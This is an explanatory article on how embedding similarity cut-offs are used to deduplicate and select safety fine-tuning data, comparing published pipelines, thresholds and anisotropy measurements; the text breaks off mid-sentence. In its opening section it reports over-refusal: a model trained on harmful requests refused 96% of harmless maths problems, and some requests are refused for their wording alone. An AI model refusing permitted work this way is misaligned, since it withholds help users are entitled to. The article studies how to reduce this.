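# Reliability of embedding similarity for selecting and weighting safety training data

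## How embedding similarity is used to choose safety training data

Safety training data are examples used to train a language model which requests to decline and which to answer. A collection can contain tens of thousands of examples, too many to compare by hand, so developers use a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a formula to measure how close two embeddings are. They use the results to delete repeats, pick out difficult examples and look for kinds of harm that the collection leaves out. These uses assume that texts with similar embeddings would have much the same effect on a model trained on them.

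### What the data contain and why developers cut them down

The core of the material is harmful requests paired with safe answers, usually refusals. Developers fine-tune a model on these pairs, which means that they train an already capable model a little further on a small, chosen set. They mix in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

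L = α · (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless requests with helpful answers)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. A high value makes the model harder to misuse but also more likely to refuse harmless questions.

The choice of harmless requests matters because a model can learn to refuse requests that merely share wording with harmful ones. A request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrase "create a video", and after refusal training the model may refuse any request containing that phrase. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 without safety training on harmful requests plus about 22,000 general-purpose instructions. The model then refused 96% of the problems in GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions. When they replaced the 22,000 instructions with 248 harmless requests, each made by removing the harmful part of a harmful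 request, refusals on the mathematics problems fell to 1%. The defence against harmful prompts weakened somewhat, with the share that got through on one benchmark rising from 1.4% to 8.0%.

Meta's developers took a similar approach in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They collected "borderline" prompts, such as a question about stealing the spotlight from a friend, and tuned the ratio of these to truly harmful ones. Their 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one. Other safety data is used to train classifiers, separate models that sort content into safe and unsafe. Each example in this data has a label instead of an answer.

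Developers have reasons to prune safety data (to make training cheaper), to balance it (harmful against harmless examples, or one type of harm against another) and to weight it (so that some examples count for more). Pruning can remove most of a dataset with little loss of protection. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), about 700 examples selected from the 40,000 in WildJailbreak, a public safety dataset, gave roughly the same protection as the full set. A keyword rule needed 21,566 examples to do this, and selection by a judging model needed 5,616. None of these methods compared examples with one another, so the result is not evidence for embedding similarity, but it does show that the number of examples needed depends heavily on which ones are kept.

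*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) splits any selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide whether to drop the example, keep it, or repeat it several times. Embedding similarity is mostly used for what the survey calls diversification, which means trying to keep the full range of a dataset with fewer items. Little of this research concerns safety, as *Pharmacist* (2025) points out, and the best-known similarity methods were first applied to general web data.

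### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a model assigns to a text, and the model that produces it is the encoder. The lists are long. The ones that researchers take from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 have 4,096 entries. To compare two of them, developers usually compute the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. Take u = (1, 2, 2) and v = (2, 1, 2). The products add up to 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, each vector has length 3, and the cosine is 8/9, or about 0.89. Doubling every entry of v would not change the cosine, because it depends only on direction. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Whether 0.89 is a high score for two texts depends on how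 the encoder spreads texts out.

Encoders differ most in how they came to place texts where they do. One way is contrastive training. The trainer supplies pairs that belong together, such as two phrasings of one question, and texts that do not belong. A common form of the loss for a text a with partner p is

loss(a) = −log [ exp(cos(a, p)/τ) / Σₓ exp(cos(a, x)/τ) ]

where x runs over p and all the non-partners, and τ is a small constant that controls how heavily the closest non-partners count. Lowering this loss pulls a towards p and pushes it away from everything else. The most useful non-partners are "hard negatives", texts that look close to a but do not match it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, used this recipe on Llama 2 with about a million training examples, drawing hard negatives from a set that another model had picked out beforehand.

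The pairs used to train an embedding model determine which texts get similar embeddings. If no pair contrasts a harmful request with a closely matching harmless one, nothing in the loss pushes the two requests' embeddings apart.

The method that takes less work is to use the hidden states of an existing language model, which are the vectors it computes while predicting the next word. Because these vectors serve prediction, they can be a poor measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one about a merger and one about an operation, that both end by reporting that the thing was "done". Just before that last word, the model has to make nearly the same prediction in both cases, so the two vectors can be close together although the sentences have almost nothing in common. On a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings,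 hidden states from Llama 2, averaged over words and layers, had a rank correlation of 0.12 with the human ratings. The vector at the last word reached 0.46. With a set of carefully worded prompts around the sentence and no retraining, the same model reached 0.77, so it already contained information about similarity that the vectors computed without prompts captured poorly.

### Semantic deduplication

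Older tools for finding duplicates compare wording, either by looking for identical strings or by estimating the Jaccard index, the share of words or word sequences that two texts have in common. Both methods miss paraphrases. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which describes a system for checking factual claims, ran a word-overlap filter over its training claims, noted that the filter missed paraphrased pairs, and added a second pass with embeddings. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) lists embedding-based clustering alongside string matching and hashing as an ordinary way to deduplicate.

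The standard recipe comes from Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*. It has five steps:

1. Embed every item with a pre-trained model.
2. Group the embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that places k centres and assigns each item to the nearest one.
3. Within each group, compute the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Treat pairs above a chosen cut-off as duplicates.
5. Keep one item from each set of duplicates and delete the others.

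Grouping the items reduces the number of comparisons. Comparing all 440 million items in Abbas and colleagues' main dataset with each other would take about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, while comparing items only within 50,000 groups takes about 4.6 × 10¹². However, the method misses duplicates that fall into different groups. Abbas and colleagues estimated that it caught about 95% of duplicates when it removed 37% of the data, and 89% when it removed 60%.

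The method became popular because of its results in training CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text, on LAION-440M, a collection of captioned web images. Removing 37% of the data did not reduce accuracy on the main image-recognition test. Removing half reduced it by less than half a percentage point and halved the training time.

That result came from image data, and the method ignored captions when it looked for duplicates. The collection was also very repetitive, with one group containing about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag. The gains were smaller for text. On C4, a large web corpus already cleaned of repeated passages, small language models reached the same quality with 10–15% less computation. The duplicates were often templated pages with only a place or a name changed. Removing such near-copies is sensible in a web crawl but risky in a safety dataset, where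 one changed word can separate a dangerous request from an innocent one.

In the original work, Abbas and colleagues used a small language model to encode text and took its raw hidden state at the last word as the embedding. This kind of vector did badly in tests by Zhang and colleagues, though those tests used other, larger models. Abbas and colleagues adjusted the cut-off by hand until the dataset had the size they wanted, without basing it on any judgement about meaning.

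This method is now available in off-the-shelf software. NVIDIA's *Semantic Deduplication*, the manual page for its data-preparation toolkit, describes the same five steps, recommends encoders trained for sentence embeddings, and advises users to experiment with the cut-off. Users can also choose which duplicate to keep.

### Hardness scores and coverage checks

Embedding distance can also rank examples by difficulty. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022) ran k-means on image embeddings and defined an image's difficulty as its cosine distance, 1 − cos, from the nearest cluster centre. Images near a centre were typical and similar to one another, while distant ones looked unusual. Keeping the most distant images worked as well as the best method that relied on human labels, as long as at least 70–80% of the data was kept. Two other findings are reasons for caution with small, imbalanced safety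 datasets. Keeping only the hardest examples helped when the starting dataset was large but hurt when it was small, though those experiments used other difficulty scores. Every score tested also made existing class imbalances worse, so the researchers had to set a minimum size for rare classes. Distance also can't separate rare, instructive requests from garbled ones, since both can lie far from every centre.

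Coverage checks are meant to find what a dataset lacks. One method measures the average distance between items, with a low average suggesting a narrow dataset. Another clusters the items and counts how many fall in each cluster. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, pooled and embedded the prompts of five public safety datasets, then grouped them into six clusters, which they labelled by type of harm with the help of a language model. The datasets were spread unevenly across the clusters, with one concentrated on privacy and another on self-harm. But those two datasets also had by far the longest prompts, with medians above 700 characters against 55–136 for the others, so some of the separation may reflect length or style, as Bennion and colleagues acknowledge. A deeper limit is that k-means clustering assigns every item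 to some cluster and creates none for a harm that no item mentions. Finding such a gap requires comparing the dataset with something outside it, such as a second dataset or a written list of harms.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has four harmless requests, meant to stop a model from refusing too much:

- A: How do I kill a Python process?
- B: How do I stop a Python process that hangs?
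- C: Why does my Python program hang?
- D: How do I kill the weeds on my patio?

Suppose also that all four land in one cluster, with these invented similarities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.92 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 0.95, no two requests match and all four stay. At 0.90, A and B match and three requests stay. At 0.70, the three Python questions all match one another, so the developer keeps one of them and the request about weeds.

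At a cut-off of 0.80, item A can match B and B can match C even though A does not match C. The rule "keep one item per group" therefore has no single meaning, and published pipelines interpret it differently. *DecomposeRL* compares each new item with one already kept. The pseudo-code of Abbas and colleagues compares it with every earlier item, including those already marked for deletion. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which presents an image-based dataset for safety classifiers, links all matching pairs into chains and keeps the best item of each chain.

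| Rule at cut-off 0.80 | Order A, B, C, D | Order A, C, B, D | Order B, A, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with kept items | A, C, D | A, C, D | B, D |
| Compare with all earlier items | A, D | A, C, D | B, D |
| Link into chains, keep the best | one of A, B, C; and D | one of A, B, C; and D | one of A, B, C; and D |

Under the first two rules, whether two or three requests survive depends only on their order. In practice, Abbas and colleagues sort items by distance from the cluster centre, and the Llama 3 developers sorted dialogues by quality multiplied by difficulty before a similar pass. A small change in a quality score can therefore delete a request that nobody has judged to be a duplicate of anything still in the dataset. The chain rule doesn't depend on order, but it can remove C because of A, even though the two don't match.

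### What "redundant" can mean

The example leaves open whether A really is redundant once B is there. The word has at least three senses, and they come apart.

Two texts can have the same wording, or nearly so. String matching and the Jaccard index measure this well, and no encoder is needed.

They can have the same intent, as A and B do. Semantic deduplication aims to find such pairs. In the original work, Abbas and colleagues distinguish "semantic duplicates", such as a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms, from "semantically redundant" items, such as photographs of two different golden retrievers in two different parks, but they expect a looser cut-off to catch both kinds. In safety data, similar wording and similar intent tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one a high score reflects. *Intent Laundering* (2026) treated pairs above its cut-off as duplicates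 because they shared both sentence structure and malicious intent.

Or the two texts can have the same effect on the trained model: after learning from one, the model gains nothing from the other. For the purpose of choosing training data this is the sense that counts, and it can be put in numbers. Training changes a model in small steps against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. One step of size η on an example z changes the loss on another example z′ by approximately

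−η · ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

If the two gradients point the same way, training on z also lowers the loss on z′. If they are perpendicular, training on z leaves the loss on z′ unchanged, and if they point in opposite directions, training on either example raises the loss on the other. *Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) builds a measure of dataset diversity on this idea. The approximation holds for a single small step from one state of the model, so it is a proxy for the effect of a whole training run.

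Texts with similar embeddings may not produce similar gradients. *GradientSpace* (2025) measured both kinds of similarity for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 500 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, and found that embedding similarity barely predicted gradient similarity. In *Spokes* (2026), a study of general training text, embedding-based diversity scores levelled off on large corpora, while gradient-based scores still differed between selections. Neither experiment used safety data, and one model with 500 ordinary sentence pairs is thin evidence for a general rule. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026), however, altered the surface form of 1,000 web texts while keeping the meaning, for instance by translation, and found that the gradients of a text and its altered version were more alike in more capable models. These findings are compatible, because a faithful translation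 is a much closer match than most pairs of similar sentences. Together they suggest that whether two texts are duplicates depends on the model being trained, which a fixed similarity cut-off on a fixed encoder does not take into account.

Similarity in general text may also be a poor guide to refusals across languages. The Llama 3 developers found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages and concluded that each language needed its own safety data. A multilingual encoder may well place a harmful request and its translation close together, so removing near-duplicates could delete the translation even though the model still needs to train on it.

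A wrong removal occurs when the pipeline deletes an example as a duplicate although it would have taught the model something new. A missed duplicate is the opposite error, in which the pipeline keeps an example that teaches the model nothing beyond what other examples teach. Both errors are defined by their effect on the trained model, so removing one of two texts with the same intent can still be a wrong removal. In the worked example, a model that has come to refuse requests because they contain the word "kill" needs request A, and B is no substitute. Request D might be, since A and D could teach that model the same lesson, but the pipeline would miss this because their similarity is only 0.58.

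Raising the cut-off reduces wrong removals but misses more duplicates. A wrong removal can do more harm because it can take out the only example of its kind, while a missed duplicate wastes computation and gives one kind of request a little too much weight. For example, the 248 requests of Xue and colleagues were useful because they were near-copies of harmful requests with the opposite answer. A pipeline that embedded only the requests and applied one cut-off to the whole mix could delete them first.

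Both errors are hard to count. A direct check would need two training runs for every disputed example, one with it and one without, and the difference would usually be too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Researchers instead use indirect measures, such as human judgements of whether two texts are duplicates, or training runs in which they remove many examples at once.

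## Similarity cut-offs in published safety data pipelines

Developers who release a safety dataset or classifier often describe how they filtered the data, and sometimes name the encoder and the cut-off. These descriptions are good evidence of what developers do, but weak evidence that the filtering helps, because a finished model's accuracy depends on every step of its development.

### Two training sets with a cut-off of 0.7

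Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025), in *AprielGuard*, describe a classifier from the software company ServiceNow that labels content as safe or unsafe and, separately, as adversarial or not. Language models wrote all of its training data. The developers compared each new record with those they already had, and discarded it if the embedding similarity was above 0.7 or the ROUGE-L score was above 0.9. ROUGE-L measures shared wording. It takes the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, works out what share of each text the series covers (P and R), and combines the two:

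ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

"Withhold the drug until the doctor arrives" and "Administer the drug until the doctor arrives" share six of their seven words, so the score is 6/7, or 0.86, and the wording rule would keep both. But changing one word in a text of eleven or more words leaves the score above 0.9. The embedding rule could delete one sentence from a pair like this whatever their length.

The encoder was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small, free model that turns each text into 384 numbers. Kasundra and colleagues give no reason for either cut-off and don't say how many records they discarded. The final training set has about 328,000 examples.

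Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, used the same encoder and the same cut-off to build a small safety dataset for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and filtered them in three steps:

1. They removed examples with matching sequences of 5 to 8 words. Large or low-quality sources got the shorter sequences, which make the filter stricter.
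2. They removed examples with a TF-IDF cosine above 0.6. TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight, so this cosine measures shared vocabulary.
3. They removed examples with an embedding similarity above 0.7.

These steps removed 92% of the collection, leaving 40,961 instructions. No counts are reported for the separate steps, and the 18 sources may have overlapped heavily, so the embedding filter could have caused most of the loss or very little of it. The only reason given for any of the similarity cut-offs is that 0.6 balances "strictness and data retention". Keeping only the examples that a judging model gave full marks then reduced the set to 2,368, and balancing by source and type of harm reduced it to 1,000.

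Wang and colleagues applied each step twice, once within the training set and once between the training set and the test questions. They used a cut-off of 0.7 for both, although the two comparisons call for different cut-offs. A low cut-off is the careful choice when comparing training data with test questions, because leaving a near-copy of a test question in the training data inflates the test score. Within the training set, a low cut-off risks removing examples that are not near-copies.

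Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples raised safety scores by an average of 40% across five models. Experiments suggest that the written-out reasoning and the judge's scores contributed to this gain, but they don't show what effect the 0.7 cut-off had.

### Other safety datasets

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of queries for testing chatbots for undesirable behaviour, used a cut-off of 0.85 and compared each query with those already accepted. That left 368 queries taken from real conversations. Human reviewers then removed 46 more, some because they were not in English and some because they were near-duplicates the filter had missed. A check like this can find missed duplicates but not wrong removals, because the reviewers see only what the filter kept.

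For images, *SafeAtlas-VL* uses a cut-off of 0.95 on CLIP embeddings. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) instead sets a target number of prompts and repeatedly deletes one of the most similar pair until that number remains. For a scenario about children, it reduced 1,630 generated questions to 800, then picked 180 at random. The paper acknowledges that too high a target leaves many near-copies and too low a target loses variety. The similarity of the last pair broken up is in effect a cut-off, but it depends on the scenario and on how repetitive the generated questions are.

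Some developers compare only words. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled prompts from seven public sources and removed near-duplicates by their estimated Jaccard index, which left about 43,000. This was meant to keep repeated prompts and slightly altered attack templates from giving one source or attack style too much weight. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation set that presents each task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. They compared only prompts with the same harm type and task type, and dropped those with a ROUGE-L score above 0.7, a cut-off taken from earlier work.

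Reports on whole language models can be much vaguer. The safety section of *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions removing near-duplicates from the pretraining data so that the model memorises less, but doesn't give a method or cut-off.

### Defaults in general tools

A developer who uses an off-the-shelf tool can accept its default cut-off. In NeMo Curator, NVIDIA's data-preparation toolkit, the user sets a value called eps, and the cosine similarity cut-off is 1 − eps. The default eps of 0.01 gives a cut-off of 0.99. The manual's quick-start example uses 0.07, which gives 0.93. Kasundra and colleagues used NeMo Curator when they generated their data, but their cut-off of 0.7 corresponds to an eps of 0.30, thirty times the default.

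In March 2026, NVIDIA's manual listed all-MiniLM-L6-v2 as the default encoder. By November the default was EmbeddingGemma, a newer encoder from Google, but neither eps value had changed. The same eps value can mean different things with different encoders, so a user who kept the default settings may now be deleting different texts. NVIDIA does advise users to look at the distribution of similarities before choosing eps, and the software can compute the similarities without deleting anything.

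Rounding also matters at such strict settings. By default, the software multiplies embeddings in 16-bit precision, where neighbouring numbers just below 1 are about 0.0005 apart. The manual's example of a strict eps is 0.001, only about twice that gap. The manual recommends 32-bit precision when a result depends on such small differences.

CuratorKIT (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for preparing fine-tuning data, has a default embedding cut-off of 0.92, and its example uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2. For ordinary fine-tuning data, it embeds the instruction and the answer together. This could help separate harmful requests from harmless near-copies, since a refusal and a helpful answer would push the two embeddings apart. But if many different harmful requests have the same stock refusal, the shared text could make the examples look more alike than the requests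 are.

The library also writes every rejected example to a file with the reason, so users can see what a cut-off removed. It tries to repair some examples that fail its other checks, such as those with weak answers, but it drops near-duplicates.

### Reasons given for the numbers

The most confident justification for a cut-off comes from outside safety research. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which builds variants of mathematics problems, describes 0.85 as widely recognised and conservative, citing earlier literature. Two of the cited works date from 2003 and 2011, long before current sentence encoders, so they can't show that 0.85 is right for those encoders. *Intent Laundering* found no universally accepted value, so it tried cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.99.

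*Fine-T2I* (2026), a dataset of prompts for image generators, uses embeddings to filter out duplicates, with a similarity cut-off of 0.8. Its prompts often share a template and differ in one important detail, so a word-overlap filter would delete them as copies. The same is true of many safety prompts. Embeddings avoid this problem only if the encoder places such prompts far enough apart, which is in doubt.

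*SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a cleaned-up set of factual questions, has the best-documented procedure. The original set contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The developers found that a cut-off of 0.77 on Google's Gemini embeddings "works well", and it removed 224 of 3,095 questions. They then checked by hand every remaining pair with a cosine above 0.4 on TF-IDF, a simple word-based score, and removed another 207, nearly as many as the embeddings had. People also made the decision before anything was deleted, and none of the safety pipelines above is reported to do this in its embedding step.

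The table lists the cosine cut-offs on one scale, with the corresponding angle between embeddings. TF-IDF cosines are in the word-overlap column because they compare vocabulary.

| Source | Data | Encoder | Cosine cut-off | Word-overlap cut-off | Items before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AprielGuard* | classifier training | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.70 (46°) | ROUGE-L 0.9 | not stated |
| Wang and colleagues | safety fine-tuning | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.70 (46°) | 5–8-word sequences; TF-IDF 0.6 | 529,816 → 40,961 |
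| *SimpleQA Verified* | factual questions | Gemini Embeddings | 0.77 (40°) | TF-IDF 0.4, then human review | 3,095 → 2,871 → 2,664 |
| *Fine-T2I* | image prompts | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.80 (37°) | – | 5,555,147 after |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | safety evaluation | a sentence encoder | 0.85 (32°) | exact copies only | 368 after; 322 after human review |
| *GSM-SEM* | mathematics problems | a text encoder | 0.85 (32°) | – | – |
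| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | general tool | all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (example) | 0.92 (23°) | estimated Jaccard 0.85 | – |
| NVIDIA, example | general tool | EmbeddingGemma | 0.93 (22°) | – | – |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | safety images | CLIP | 0.95 (18°) | – | – |
| NVIDIA, default | general tool | EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 (8°) | – | – |
| Uppaal and colleagues | safety evaluation | none | – | ROUGE-L 0.7 | 805 after, including added rewordings |

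Differences between encoders may explain some of this spread, but not all of it, since published cut-offs for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone run from 0.70 to 0.92, or to 0.99 if NVIDIA's earlier default is included. The type of data could explain part of the rest, since NVIDIA's tool is meant for large document collections, while the two safety training sets consist largely of prompts and conversations. Generated data is also repetitive, which is a reason to use a low cut-off. But harmful requests are already similar to one another, so a low cut-off is more likely to treat requests as duplicates when they differ in an important way. The two text-based safety training sets have the lowest cut-offs in the table, and neither comes with a check of what the embedding filter deleted.

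### Pruning what a simple classifier can predict

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) treated redundancy differently, deleting the examples whose labels were easiest to guess from the words alone. They were training safety classifiers for Southeast Asian languages on generated data, where safe examples tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be commands. A classifier trained on such data can get the right label from the form of the sentence and learn little about harm.

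To do this they built a bag-of-words classifier, which only sees which words a text contains and ignores their order. The weight of a word v for a label y is

w = p(v, y) · log [ p(v, y) / (p(v) p(y)) ]

where p(v, y) is the share of examples that contain the word and have the label. Suppose half of all examples are harmful and a word occurs in 10% of them all. If the word has nothing to do with harm, 5% of examples will contain it and be harmful, and the weight is 0. If the figure is 9%, the weight is 0.09 × ln 1.8, or about 0.05. Each round deletes the 0.2% of examples whose correct label the classifier predicts most confidently, then rebuilds the classifier from what is left. The limit was 100 rounds. Going from 1 million to 870,000 examples per language, as they did, takes about 70.

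Unlike a cosine filter, this method uses the labels. If a harmful request and a harmless one have almost the same words, the classifier tends to give both the same label and be wrong about one of them, and the method keeps that one. A cosine filter that ignores labels could delete either. The drawback is that this method can delete an example because it contains a few telltale words, even if nothing else in the dataset covers its subject.

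Tasawong and colleagues had 32 native speakers check 100 examples each, and the speakers rated about 80% as high quality. They checked only the finished dataset, so their ratings don't establish whether the 130,000 examples deleted per language would have been useful. The trained classifiers did well on safety benchmarks, but that result reflects the whole pipeline, including the new data and the labelling method.

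### Adding rewordings on purpose

Several of these developers also added rewordings to their data, although semantic deduplication is supposed to remove them. Tasawong and colleagues generated paraphrases of their prompts so that the classifier would stop relying on particular wording, and kept only those that a language model judged to have the same meaning. A bag-of-words filter can be used after this step because it doesn't delete a text for resembling another one. A cosine filter with a low cut-off might have removed most of the paraphrases.

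Kasundra and colleagues filtered at a similarity cut-off of 0.7, then added misspellings, paraphrases and reordered sentences to make the classifier more robust. Wang and colleagues also added data after filtering. To reduce needless refusals, they had a model turn each of their 1,000 harmful requests into a harmless request with a similar structure. Many of the added texts would probably have failed the filter that the original data had to pass.

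Filtering before generating rewordings can be justified, because the filter removes whatever repetition the sources happened to contain and the developer then adds variation evenly and with known labels. But it implies that these developers did not take a high similarity score to mean that a text had no training value. It is also unclear whether the rewordings they deleted, some of them written by people, were more useful than the ones they generated.

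Uppaal and colleagues found some evidence that rewording matters, at least for testing. After removing near-duplicates, they added four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt, which brought the set to 805 prompts for 115 tasks. When they ran language models on these prompts, small changes in wording moved some answers from safe to unsafe. A test set with one phrasing per request would have missed this. Their set was built only for evaluation, so it doesn't show whether training on several phrasings fixes the problem.

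## Measurements of how dominant directions and word frequency distort similarity

A cosine similarity of 0.85 can mean that two requests are nearly identical with one encoder but only loosely related with another. One cause is anisotropy, the concentration of embeddings in a few directions, which can make unrelated texts look similar. Another is frequency bias, in which how common the words are affects similarity scores independently of what they mean. Researchers have measured anisotropy in dozens of encoders, including all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which the developers of two safety training sets used with a similarity cut-off of 0.7. Most studies of frequency bias use older models.

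### The first measurements

In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found that the static word embeddings they tested, which give each word the same vector in every context, shared a sizeable common mean and a few dominant directions. Removing both improved results on word-similarity and text-classification tasks.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) drew words at random from different sentences and averaged the cosines between their vectors in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. These language models give a word a different vector in each sentence. The average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. In GPT-2, it was roughly 0.6 from the second layer to the eighth, then rose steeply, and in the last layer any two words had a cosine close to 1.

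Other scores from such a model mean little without this baseline. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two occurrences of "dog" with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than two random words typically are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the baseline from every other measurement.

Ethayarajh described the vectors as lying in a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few very large entries. Each entry adds one term to the cosine, so they measured each entry's contribution by averaging its term over 500,000 random pairs of words. In two layers of the model XLNet, one of the 768 entries contributed more than 99% of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, the largest entry averaged 180, while the others averaged close to 0.

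The dominant entries had little to do with meaning. Their values depended heavily on whether the token was a full stop or came first in the text. When Timkey and van Schijndel set these entries to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet, the models' predictions barely changed.

### How a shared direction shifts every score

The effect on cut-offs follows from a short calculation. Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and the same component a along a common direction m. Each embedding is then

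u = a·m + √(1 − a²)·r

where r is a unit vector perpendicular to m and carries whatever is particular to the text. When two such embeddings are multiplied, the cross terms vanish because m is perpendicular to both remainders, which leaves

cos(u, u′) = a² + (1 − a²)·c

where c is the cosine of the two remainders. Take a pair with c = 0.7. On an encoder with a² = 0.6 the score is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. On one with a² = 0.1 it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73. A cut-off of 0.85 removes one text of the pair on the first encoder and keeps both on the second, although the texts are equally close in everything that distinguishes them from other texts.

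Solving for c shows what a cut-off t demands of the remainders:

c = (t − a²) / (1 − a²)

Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, measured the shared part in 38 encoders by averaging each encoder's embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. For embeddings of length 1, the squared length of this average vector equals the expected cosine between two sentences drawn at random, so it can be used as an estimate of a². The table uses their measurements for five encoders, with c calculated from the formula. The values are approximate because the shared part varies somewhat from text to text.

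| Encoder | a² | c needed at cut-off 0.70 | c needed at cut-off 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 0.72 | −0.08 | 0.46 |
| bge-base-en | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| snowflake-arctic-embed-m | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The shared direction hardly affects similarity in all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so the 0.7 cut-off in those two safety training sets is about as low as it looks, and anisotropy does not explain or justify it. A developer who kept the 0.7 but switched to bge-base-en would probably delete most of the dataset, because two texts would count as duplicates even if they were barely related apart from the shared direction. With multilingual-e5-large-instruct, two random sentences would typically score above 0.7. The shared part can differ widely even between encoders with similar names. It is about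 0.67 for GIST-all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and 0.04 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

Hugging Face's *bge base en*, the developers' model card for the BGE encoders, warns that similarity scores fall between about 0.6 and 1, and recommends choosing a cut-off from the distribution of scores on the user's own data. It also recommends version 1.5 as a partial remedy, which fits the drop from 0.67 to 0.35 in the table. In a forum post, *Cosine Similarity is always HIGH*, a user of another encoder, GTE-large, reported comparing two texts with a sentence about a person telling their name. A string of random letters had a similarity of 0.79 to that sentence, and "My name is Edward" had 0.84.

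The size of the shared part also depends on the prompt. Some encoders accept a task instruction before the text. When Ren and colleagues put a classification instruction before the sentences, the shared part for multilingual-e5-large-instruct rose from 0.72 to about 0.86. Language made much less difference. For the same encoder, the average vector from ten languages pointed in nearly the same direction as the average from English alone (cosine 0.97).

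When the texts in a dataset are all about one subject, their embeddings can share an additional component. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, reported a median cosine of 0.833 between arbitrary pairs of papers, presumably due partly to the encoder and partly to the common subject. Safety datasets are also narrow, so the values of a² measured on Wikipedia may be too low for a collection of harmful requests, even with all-MiniLM-L6-v2.

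A shared part of equal size in every embedding does not change the order of the similarity scores. Since 1 − a² is positive, a pair with a higher c always gets a higher cosine, and each text keeps the same nearest neighbour. Squared distances between embeddings all shrink by the same factor, 1 − a², so clustering also gives the same groups. The shared part therefore doesn't affect developers who adjust the cut-off until the dataset has a chosen size, as Abbas and colleagues did in *SemDeDup*, but it causes problems for those who copy a cut-off from another pipeline.

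### When a few dimensions change the order

An entry that is large and varies from text to text does change the order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an encoder produces vectors of three entries, and that the first depends only on whether the text ends in a full stop:

- A = (4, 2, 0), a request that ends in a full stop
- B = (0, 2, 0), the same request without the full stop
- C = (4, 0, 2), an unrelated request that ends in a full stop

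A has a cosine of 0.45 with B and 0.80 with C. Without the first entry of each vector, these would be 1 and 0. Any cut-off low enough to include B, the true duplicate, also includes C, the false one.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether a few large entries determine which words count as similar or only shift all cosines by a constant amount. They removed the largest entries and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. Little changed in static word vectors or in the early layers of most models. In BERT's next-to-last layer, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variation in the old ones after one entry was removed. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% after one entry was removed, but 23% after three were. In those two layers, a few entries mostly determined which words counted as similar.

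### Parupudi's comparison of 19 encoders

These results come from the word vectors of models that were not trained to compare texts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) is the broadest test of whether the problem extends to the encoders that developers now use. It covers 19 encoders, from 22 million to 7 billion parameters, and 19 formulas for comparing vectors, none of which needs fitting. Seven datasets supply sentence pairs with human labels: three with graded similarity ratings, two with labels for paraphrases, and two with labels for whether one sentence follows from the other. Parupudi scored each combination by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the formula puts the pairs in the same order as the labels and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

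To describe each encoder, Parupudi used one number, the share of the total variance that belongs to the single most variable entry:

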